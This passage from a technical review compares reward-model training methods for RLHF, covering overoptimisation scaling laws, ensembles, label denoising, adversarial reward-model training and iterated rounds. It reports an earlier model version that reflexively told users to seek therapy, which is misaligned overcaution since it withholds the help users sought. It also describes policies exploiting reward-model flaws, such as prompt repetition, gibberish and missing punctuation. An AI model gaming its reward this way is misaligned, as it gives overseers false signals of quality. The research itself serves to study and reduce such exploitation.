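After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so the two effects can't be separated using those five alone. An average of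 variance and accuracy predicted the gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance doesn't guarantee success either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the small RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and the scores it gave rose the most in training. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's usual responses and similar scores to another's. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well at best-of-16 selection but badly in PPO, though Malik and colleagues don't report the variance of those models' scores.

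### Whether normalisation solves the problem

PPO programs often rescale rewards or advantages, which might seem to make small score differences harmless. In the three-response example, multiplying the accurate reward model's scores by about 55 gives them the same variance as the other model's scores. The policy would then learn about as quickly from the accurate model as from the other, and it would be learning from a fully correct ranking.

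The Pythia experiments put all the reward models on a common overall scale, so the differences in variance in the table are not just differences in units. The researchers also tried multiplying the rewards in preliminary tests, and the trends stayed the same. They argue that random error in the estimated updates can obscure a weak useful signal, and that rescaling magnifies both. For example, if PPO's value function is off by 0.05, its error is five times the gap between rewards of 0.52 and 0.51, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

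The result also depends on which responses the program rescales together. GRPO typically divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. The accurate reward model's three advantages then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, about as large as the other model's (1.41, −0.82 and −0.59), and the simple version of the problem disappears. PPO programs usually normalise over a whole batch of prompts. Suppose a batch contains one prompt with scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 and another with scores of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1. After normalisation, the best response to the first prompt has an advantage of about 0.03, compared with about 2 for the best response to the second, so the policy still learns very little from the first prompt.

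The KL penalty also limits how strongly the policy can prefer A when the scores are close. With β at 0.05 and scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the exact solution to the PPO objective gives A a probability of only about 40%, however long training lasts. With scores of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, it gives A almost 100%. Normalising the advantages afterwards doesn't change this, because it scales the reward and the KL penalty together. The policy could prefer A more strongly only if the rewards were scaled up before the penalty was subtracted, or if β were lowered.

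Normalisation therefore weakens the argument when a reward model's scores are accurate but uniformly too small. It weakens the argument less when scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, or when the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. The paper reports that its conclusions also hold for GRPO, but its GRPO runs are part of the experiment on different starting policies, so they don't directly test the squeezed reward model.

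### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and variance but produce different policies. Suppose a third reward model scores A, B and C at 0.9, 1.0 and 0.0. Like the model that scores them at 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly and has a variance of about 0.20, but it wrongly ranks B above A.

If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy starts with an average true reward of 0.5. Training on the third reward model first raises this average, because the policy stops producing C. With no KL penalty, the policy later shifts from A to B, and the average returns to 0.5. The score from that reward model rises throughout. The other reward model leads the policy to A, which has a true reward of 1.

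*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops this idea into a theory of which mistakes harm training and which are harmless or even helpful. It proposes accuracy measures that weight each mistake by the harm it would do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason, such as its length. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write an explanation along with their choice. Their accuracy poorly predicted the performance of the policies trained with them. A score that also takes the explanation into account had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark, HelpSteer3.

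*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model also led to the best results on ArenaHard, an automated chat test, after correcting for style. But a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better ArenaHard result, and a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

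How well accuracy predicts the outcome of training can depend heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with GRPO on prompts in several languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. Accuracy can be a useful predictor if the test pairs call for the same judgements as the final task, but CARE may not predict other skills as well.

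### Low average error and large losses

Even a very accurate reward model can fail if its few mistakes are on responses that training will make common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) studies this by comparing a reward model's average error on its data distribution with the policy's regret, which is how much less true reward the policy gets than the best possible policy.

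If a reward model's average error is low enough, the policy trained on it provably has low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. How low the error must be depends on how well the data cover the responses that a policy could learn to write.

Suppose the best responses have a true reward of 0.9, and one bad kind of response, which makes up 1 in 10,000 responses in the reward model's data, has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives this bad kind a 1.0 and scores every other response correctly. Its average error on the data is 0.0001, but a policy that maximises its score would write only the bad kind and get a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

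To rule out this failure, the average error would have to be below 0.00009, which would guarantee that the bad response scores less than 0.9. If only 1 in a million responses were of the bad kind, the error would have to be 100 times lower still. No ordinary test set could measure errors that small.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain even with a KL penalty. In the example, always writing the bad response has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, from a starting policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.46. After this penalty, always writing the bad response would still score higher than the starting policy if the starting policy's average score were below 0.54. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also limit real improvements.

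These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often PPO fails this way. In the two-dimensional example from Ackermann and colleagues, the true reward rose at first, then declined as the reward model lost accuracy. But that reward model had only four hidden units, so the example can't show how quickly a full-sized one would fail.

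## Single PPO runs with an improved reward model

To test whether a better reward model improves PPO, some researchers use a gold reward, some train a second reward model on separate data and look for the point where the two models disagree, and some look mainly at how steady the training curves are.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated RLHF by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response counted as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 pairs and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs.

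The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The researchers chose this formula because it fitted better than the others they tried. It can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

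The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, so at the peak log d = α/β − 1, and

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at that point is β × d. If training continues until d is e (about 2.7) times as large, the whole gain is gone. Because β sits inside an exponent, a small change in it moves the peak a long way, as these made-up values with α = 1 illustrate:

| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gain in gold reward at the peak |
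|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 nats | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 nats | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 |

In the PPO runs, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected rise in quality is then a fixed share of the rise in the proxy:

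Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, quality is expected to rise by 2 when the proxy rises by 3. This noise reduces the gain but never makes quality fall. The researchers therefore attribute the fall, and most of β, to the proxy's errors on responses outside its training distribution.

If they are right, β reflects how accurate a reward model remains under response shift. But they measured only the proxies' loss on held-out pairs like the training data, not their accuracy on the policy's later responses. They suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. Malik and colleagues' PPO runs suggest that it isn't true when the reward models have different base models.

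Training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β changed less regularly than they did with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 pairs gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same pairs gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655, so the benefit came from new pairs rather than longer training.

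Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for a more exact rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach rose roughly in line with √(log M). This is slow growth, since √(log M) rises only from 2.6 to 3.7 between a thousand and a million comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost as well, while one with √M fitted much worse.

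Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses from a fixed set of 8,192 for each prompt, rather than training policies. The fixed set limits the KL divergence to about 9 nats. They leave open whether PPO follows the same rule.

The curve that Gao and colleagues found also applies beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

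Two other changes to the PPO runs, a larger policy and a KL penalty, made less difference than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty made the run settle earlier, much like stopping training early, but didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL. The researchers warn that this result for the penalty may depend on their PPO settings.

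The gold reward can also be higher for a wrong answer than for the right one. In one example, a small proxy picked the best of many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it picked the right one, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55. Averages over many prompts are more reliable than one riddle, but the simulation leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want.

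### A second reward model as a check

Real preference data have no gold reward. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF data, split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies on the first reward model with PPO and scored them with both. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats lowered the reward by only 0.1.

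The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the second. The same gap eventually appeared in every run. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained on small reward models eventually received poor scores from the largest one.

A gap between the two scores means that the first reward model overstates the improvement, but the policy may still be getting better. The lack of a gap doesn't prove quality, because the two reward models can share errors. Suppose PPO raises the true quality by 1.0. Both reward models also overvalue a certain tone, which adds 0.5 to each score, and the first has a flaw of its own, which adds another 0.3. The first model's score rises by 1.8 and the second's by 1.5. The gap is only 0.3, although the first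 model overstates the gain by 0.8.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their two reward models learned from the same kinds of responses and the same group of crowd workers, so shared mistakes are likely. Overoptimisation may therefore have begun before 150,000 samples. That figure also depends on the data and PPO settings, so it's not a safe limit for other runs.

For much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to √KL. This is expected when the policy has changed only a little, because a change of size ε raises the score in proportion to ε and the KL divergence in proportion to ε².

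Some of these runs also suggest that PPO can become unstable when responses differ from the reward model's training data. Almost all of that data came from models with 52 billion parameters, so it didn't resemble the responses of much smaller policies. Smaller policies were harder to keep stable, and the researchers stopped some runs early, though even policies more than fifty times smaller than those models improved. The researchers consider the unfamiliar responses a likely cause of the instability, but small language models may also be harder to train with PPO for other reasons.

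The researchers also checked for problems by comparing the policy's scores with those in the human preference data. In an earlier version of the project, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the range, where the reward model had few training examples, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. At that stage, many policies told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. The reward model had learned that such cautious answers were better than harmful ones, but its training data included few responses that were both safe and useful.

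### Correcting noisy labels

Wang and colleagues asked whether cleaner training data for the reward model would make PPO more stable. They started from the average score gaps of the ten reward models described earlier, which help identify labels that are probably wrong or ambiguous.

To check this, the researchers sorted the training pairs by average gap, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the other six were useful. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy improved considerably.

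They then trained an ordinary reward model and four others on the full data. One used flipped labels for the pairs that seemed wrong, another added a margin to every pair, and a third did both. The fourth combined the margin with soft labels for pairs whose average gap was negative.

A soft label tells the reward model not to be too sure. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled preference, the loss is

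−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 0.9, or a score gap of 2.2. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model can become extremely confident in a wrong label.

A margin m has the opposite effect on clear pairs, because it asks for a larger gap:

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m)

For a gap of 0.8, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin for each pair was its average gap across the ten reward models. (The paper's equation has the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

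The researchers ran PPO on Llama 2 7B without a KL penalty. Late in training, KL rose quickly and fluctuated widely with the ordinary reward model and the one that had only a margin. With the three reward models trained on corrected or softened labels, KL rose steadily and almost linearly, and the perplexity of the policy's responses was also steadier.

Choosing reward models by their accuracy on the original validation labels would have favoured the wrong ones. The ordinary and margin-only models reached higher accuracy on those labels than the other three before declining. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise shared by the training and validation labels. The other three were more consistent and did better overall on two further validation sets, one labelled by GPT-4 and the other containing only pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original labels.

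However, KL can grow faster than linearly while the policy is still improving. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, which also had no KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the gold reward still rose for a while. The large fluctuations are therefore better evidence of a problem than the faster rise.

Differences in the scale of the reward scores could explain some of the steadiness. Wang and colleagues note that their reward models' scores cover different ranges, and a wider range can make PPO change the policy more. Putting all the reward models on a common scale before training would separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of smaller scores. Several runs per reward model would show how much the curves vary by chance.

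GPT-4 Turbo compared the final policies' responses to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. All four modified reward models led to much better responses to the harmful prompts than the unmodified reward model did, but the improvement on ordinary prompts was smaller. One of the four was the margin-only model, whose KL curve was not steady, so a better final policy did not require a steady KL curve.

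These experiments measured PPO's stability and the quality of the resulting policies, but not the denoised reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar data. All three validation sets came from the same HH-RLHF data as the training pairs. The paper's out-of-distribution tests cover only MetaRM, its method for running several rounds of PPO. Cleaner labels may have made the reward models better at judging new responses, or smoothed their scores in some other way that suits PPO.

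### Contrastive learning

The ordinary reward model's internal representations of preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two versions of the same input and different ones to different inputs.

The researchers used two existing methods, SimCSE and SwAV. SimCSE passes the same text through the network twice, randomly switching off a different 5% of the network's internal signals each time. It then trains the network to make the two representations more similar to each other and less similar to those of other texts in the batch. SwAV groups representations into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of one version of a text from the other version. The researchers applied each method either to the individual responses or to the difference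 between the two responses in a pair.

Neither contrastive method uses the preference labels. Both help the reward model distinguish between responses, but only the usual Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score the preferred response higher. The total loss was the Bradley–Terry loss plus a weighted contrastive loss.

In PPO without a KL penalty, rewards were more stable with these reward models than with the ordinary one. The resulting policies did slightly better in GPT-4's evaluations, and SimCSE applied to individual responses did best overall. But the curves show only the proxy reward, and the researchers didn't report these reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar prompts or responses.

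The contrastive reward models also differed from the others in more than the contrastive loss. They trained with batches of 16 pairs instead of 32, so they made twice as many updates in one pass over the data. Their Bradley–Terry loss also included the altered versions of each response as well as the originals. Either difference could have made them more robust without contrastive learning.

### Preserving what the language model has learned

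*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured both accuracy on unfamiliar data and results in PPO. Its method is based on a possible weakness in how developers build reward models. They add a scoring layer with random initial weights, and training it can distort what the rest of the network learned from ordinary text. This distortion may matter little on familiar pairs but more on unfamiliar ones.

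Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the language model's original output layer beside the new scoring layer. Both use the same internal representations, and training minimises

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The most stable version of the text loss trains the network to give a high probability to the preferred responses, so the network has to remain a working language model while it learns to score. The method needs no additional data and only one reward model.

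The researchers trained reward models from Gemma-2B on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They tested the models on new pairs from that collection and on two datasets with different prompts and responses, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
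| With a margin | 400,000 | 72.0% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| With soft labels | 400,000 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With a margin | 40,000 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| With soft labels | 40,000 | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
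| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, GRM gained 1.1 points on familiar data but 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, it was more accurate on both unfamiliar datasets than an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as much data. Leaving the network unchanged and training only a new scoring layer did much worse (63.8% on Unified-Feedback with 400,000 pairs), so the network needs to adapt to the preference data.

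The table is also relevant to the denoising experiments because it shows that margins and soft labels did not consistently improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. This suggests that they don't make a reward model generalise better by themselves. But Yang and colleagues used them as general training techniques, whereas Wang and colleagues used the votes of ten reward models to decide which labels to soften and how large each margin should be.

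For the PPO experiments, Yang and colleagues trained new reward models on 20,000 pairs and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They report that GRM greatly reduced overoptimisation in both PPO and best-of-N sampling, and that it was robust to wrong labels in the training data.

The accuracy tests and the PPO runs aren't directly comparable, however, because they used different reward models and different kinds of shift. The accuracy tests changed both prompts and responses, while PPO used prompts from the same collection as the reward models' training data, so the shift there was mainly in the responses. The gold model was also trained on all of Unified-Feedback, including the pairs used to train the proxies, and might share some of their mistakes. The results support the idea that better generalisation makes PPO more reliable, but they don't establish that the gains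 on HHH-Alignment and in PPO have the same cause.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. The simplest way to use one in PPO is to average its scores. More cautious methods take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three reward models score response A at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and response B at 2.6, 0.4 and 0.6. B has the higher average (1.2 against 1.0), but only because one model scores it far higher than the others do. With λ at 1, the penalty reduces B to 0.2 and A to 0.9, so PPO trains the policy toward A. If all three models overrated B at about 2.5, none of these methods would help. The check with a second reward model has the same limit.

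In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an ensemble of three reward models was 1.9 to 3.4 points more accurate than a single ordinary one on unfamiliar data, and about 1 point more accurate on familiar data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier work, including papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues (both 2023), as showing that ensembles can slow the exploitation of reward models during policy training but can't prevent it. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper, *Helping or Herding?*, refers to the risk that an ensemble's members all make the same mistakes.

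Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on unusual responses designed to cause disagreement. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add noise early in training and become useful only after the policy has moved far from its starting point.

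### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, instead uses disagreement to search for bad responses that a reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model to score them lower.

The search uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy as an attacker. If a response scores above the starting policy's average on the target reward model, the attacker's reward is

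target score − λ × second reward model's score

Responses that score below the average get a much lower reward. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 2 on both gets −18. So the attacker learns to write responses that score well only on the target. The researchers keep the responses whose two scores differ by an unusually large amount. They pair each one with a good response from the starting policy and label the good response as preferred, so no human has to label the pairs.

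They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two repetitions, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

The attacks made leading reward models of the time prefer the worse of two responses. Human judges confirmed that this happened in all of the sampled attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% of those on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% of those on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to text without punctuation. The same Skywork model later came first in Luo and colleagues' competition, so a reward model that does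 well on responses from ordinary language models can still fail on responses written to exploit it.

The researchers tested the improved reward models by using them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policies with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. On real preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with ensembles or with Liu and colleagues' RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts to the training data. In a simulation with a gold reward, the Adv-RM policy showed little sign of overoptimisation.

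However, Adv-RM improved the best policy only slightly. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward peaked after about 50 steps, and a developer who stopped there would have had a policy nearly as good. The main benefit of Adv-RM is that the developer no longer needs to know exactly when to stop, which is hard to judge without a gold reward.

Two large language models and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the run on real preference data, and these judges can be fooled too. When Nemotron was the target of the attacks, one of the language models, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of them as successful, while human judges confirmed 83%. If the judges also missed flaws in the trained policies, quality may have begun to fall earlier than it appeared to, for both kinds of reward model.

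Adv-RM made training more stable and the reward model more resistant to one kind of unfamiliar response, but it barely changed ordinary accuracy. The average score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain of 2.9 points on difficult chat questions and a loss of 1.1 on easier ones. A developer who compared the two reward models only on that benchmark would have seen little reason to use Adv-RM, which took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adv-RM's search also can't find responses that both reward models overrate, so a policy could still learn to exploit those.

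## Several rounds with simulated preference labels

Developers can improve the reward model over several rounds. In each round, they label the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and run PPO again. Most controlled experiments on this process use a gold reward model to simulate the new labels.

### Four rounds of PPO

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy was Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others. The instructions and the 7-billion-parameter gold reward model came from AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback.

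Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy (the SFT model in round one) wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold reward model labelled one response in each pair as preferred.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model for five passes over the preference data, always starting from the same small language model.
4. PPO trained a policy on the proxy for 6,000 steps.

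Every 300 steps, the proxy and the gold reward model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. The KL coefficient β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02, which did almost nothing to keep the policy near its starting point. Wolf and colleagues ran eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four. Each seed took about 35 hours to train on one GPU, plus 18 hours of gold scoring.

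### Three choices in every round

After the first round, there are several preference datasets, reward models and policies. Wolf and colleagues compared ways of using them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's pairs; all pairs so far; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward model | The latest one; the average score of all so far; the lowest score of all so far; one network with their average weights |
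| Starting policy | The SFT model; the previous round's final policy; a blend of policies |

Pooling all the data gives the reward model 4,000 pairs by round four, while the other two data options give it 1,000. Averaging the scores of four reward models means running all four during PPO, whereas averaging their weights produces a single network, which takes less compute to run.

The blended policy also averages weights:

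new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

If η is 0.5, the new policy starts halfway between the previous round's initial and final policies. If η is 1, PPO continues from where it stopped.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Experiments on overoptimisation usually compare the average proxy reward with the average gold reward. But two reward models can have similar average scores and still give their highest scores to different responses, and PPO makes responses with high proxy scores more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

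They first rescaled each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For proxy scores a and gold scores b, the measure is then

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a′ and b′ are other scores from the same reward model, and k measures how close two scores are. One version they used is k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

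Suppose the gold reward model scores half the responses −1 and the other half 1, while the proxy scores 80% of them −0.5 and the other 20% 2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so comparing their averages would show no difference. The three averages in the formula are about 0.568, 0.694 and 0.545, so MMD² is about 0.17. The measure detects the 20% of responses that the proxy scores far above the highest gold score.

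However, MMD ignores which response got which score. If the gold reward model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scores the same responses 3, 2 and 1, the two distributions are identical, although the proxy ranks every pair wrongly. A high MMD does show that the two reward models score responses differently, but they can have a low MMD and still prefer different responses.

### Results over the four rounds

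With pooled data and the policy restarted from the SFT model each round, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. The gains became small after round three, and a little overoptimisation remained in round four. In every round, the MMD rose again once the policy had moved far enough from the SFT model, and it rose fastest in round one.

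In round one, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By round four, it stayed positive at high KL with all three data options. Zero has no special meaning on the gold model's scale, so the comparison between rounds matters more than the sign. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in round two. Sampling from every round did slightly better than using only the latest pairs.

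The researchers grouped checkpoints by KL divergence before averaging over the seeds. If only a few runs reached the highest KL values, the averages there depend on those runs.

Using only the latest pairs gave a consistently low MMD in round four, but a lower gold reward than using pooled data. This is consistent with a limitation of MMD, since matching the gold model's distribution of scores is easier than matching its preferences.

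Combining reward models helped less than combining data. With 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights was about as good as using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, using the average or the lowest score worked considerably better, and by round four both came close to pooling the data.

Restarting from the SFT model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. When the policy was restarted each time and the data were sampled the same way, results improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A retrained reward model can give bad behaviour a low score, but PPO can only reinforce an alternative if the policy still produces one.

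Blended policies improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but they didn't catch up with the restarted ones. Blending also failed to recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. But restarting discards any real improvement in the previous policy, so the new policy has to relearn it within 6,000 steps.

### Whether a learned reward can train a fresh policy

Restarting with a fresh policy tests the reward model more severely than continuing to train the existing policy, because the fresh policy has to pass through behaviour that the existing one abandoned long ago. A policy that develops alongside the reward model can end up behaving well even if the final reward model misjudges that earlier behaviour.

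In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in simulated robots and grid worlds, where the true reward is known. They alternated between training a policy, which they call the sampler, and updating the reward model with comparisons of the sampler's behaviour. They then froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from random weights, and measured the new policy's true reward.

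One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total training over those rounds varied from 1 million to 8 million time steps. For each training length, the researchers trained ten reward models and five fresh policies on each model. When the sampler trained longer, it performed better, but the fresh policies performed worse.

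The likely reason, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a sampler with more practice soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two good runs. In one example with 8 million steps, the data were concentrated at high true rewards, while in another with 1 million steps they covered the range much more evenly. A reward model trained on the concentrated data would get little information about how to go from stumbling to running. In a small grid world, extra practice did not cause the same harm.

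In a larger grid world, the agent earned reward by staying in one of two rooms. Some fresh policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the sampler, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. The reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places in the other room, which the sampler had rarely visited. With an ensemble of five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its sampler.

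*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the fresh-policy test with rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. New policies came close to the best possible results in all three. But in glucose monitoring, the policy got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as they used during the repair.

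Language models are an easier case in one respect, because PPO starts from an SFT model that already writes sensible answers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the later reward models could train a fresh copy of the same SFT model. The experiment doesn't show that they could train a different language model, and Malik and colleagues' poor PPO results with mismatched base models are a reason to doubt it.

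### More data or wider coverage

Pooling trains the reward model both on responses from several policies and on more pairs. With 1,000 pairs a round, the effect of the extra pairs could be large. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, though they used different models and data.

Diminishing returns from more data could also explain part of the slowdown after round three. Aouad and colleagues found that the best reachable gold reward rises roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If PPO followed the same rule, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons would help about 2.6 times as much as going from 3,000 to 4,000.

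One comparison by Wolf and colleagues holds the amount of data constant. When they used only the latest pairs, the reward models in rounds one and four both learned from 1,000 pairs, and PPO started from the SFT model both times. The responses came from different policies, and the collapse at high KL was gone by round four. This is good evidence that labels on a later policy's responses help even without more data, although it comes from the setup with only four seeds.

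Pooling probably beat the other data options more because it used more data than because it covered more policies. A sample of 1,000 pairs from all rounds covers more policies than the latest 1,000 pairs, but it did only slightly better. Pooling used four times as many pairs and did better than either. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also need one reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the SFT model and another trained on 4,000 from the latest policy.

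The HalfCheetah results show that pooling comparisons across rounds doesn't guarantee good coverage. McKinney and colleagues kept the comparisons from all rounds and used 2,000 of them in every run, but the reward models still differed in how well they could train a fresh policy, depending on which states the sampler had visited most.

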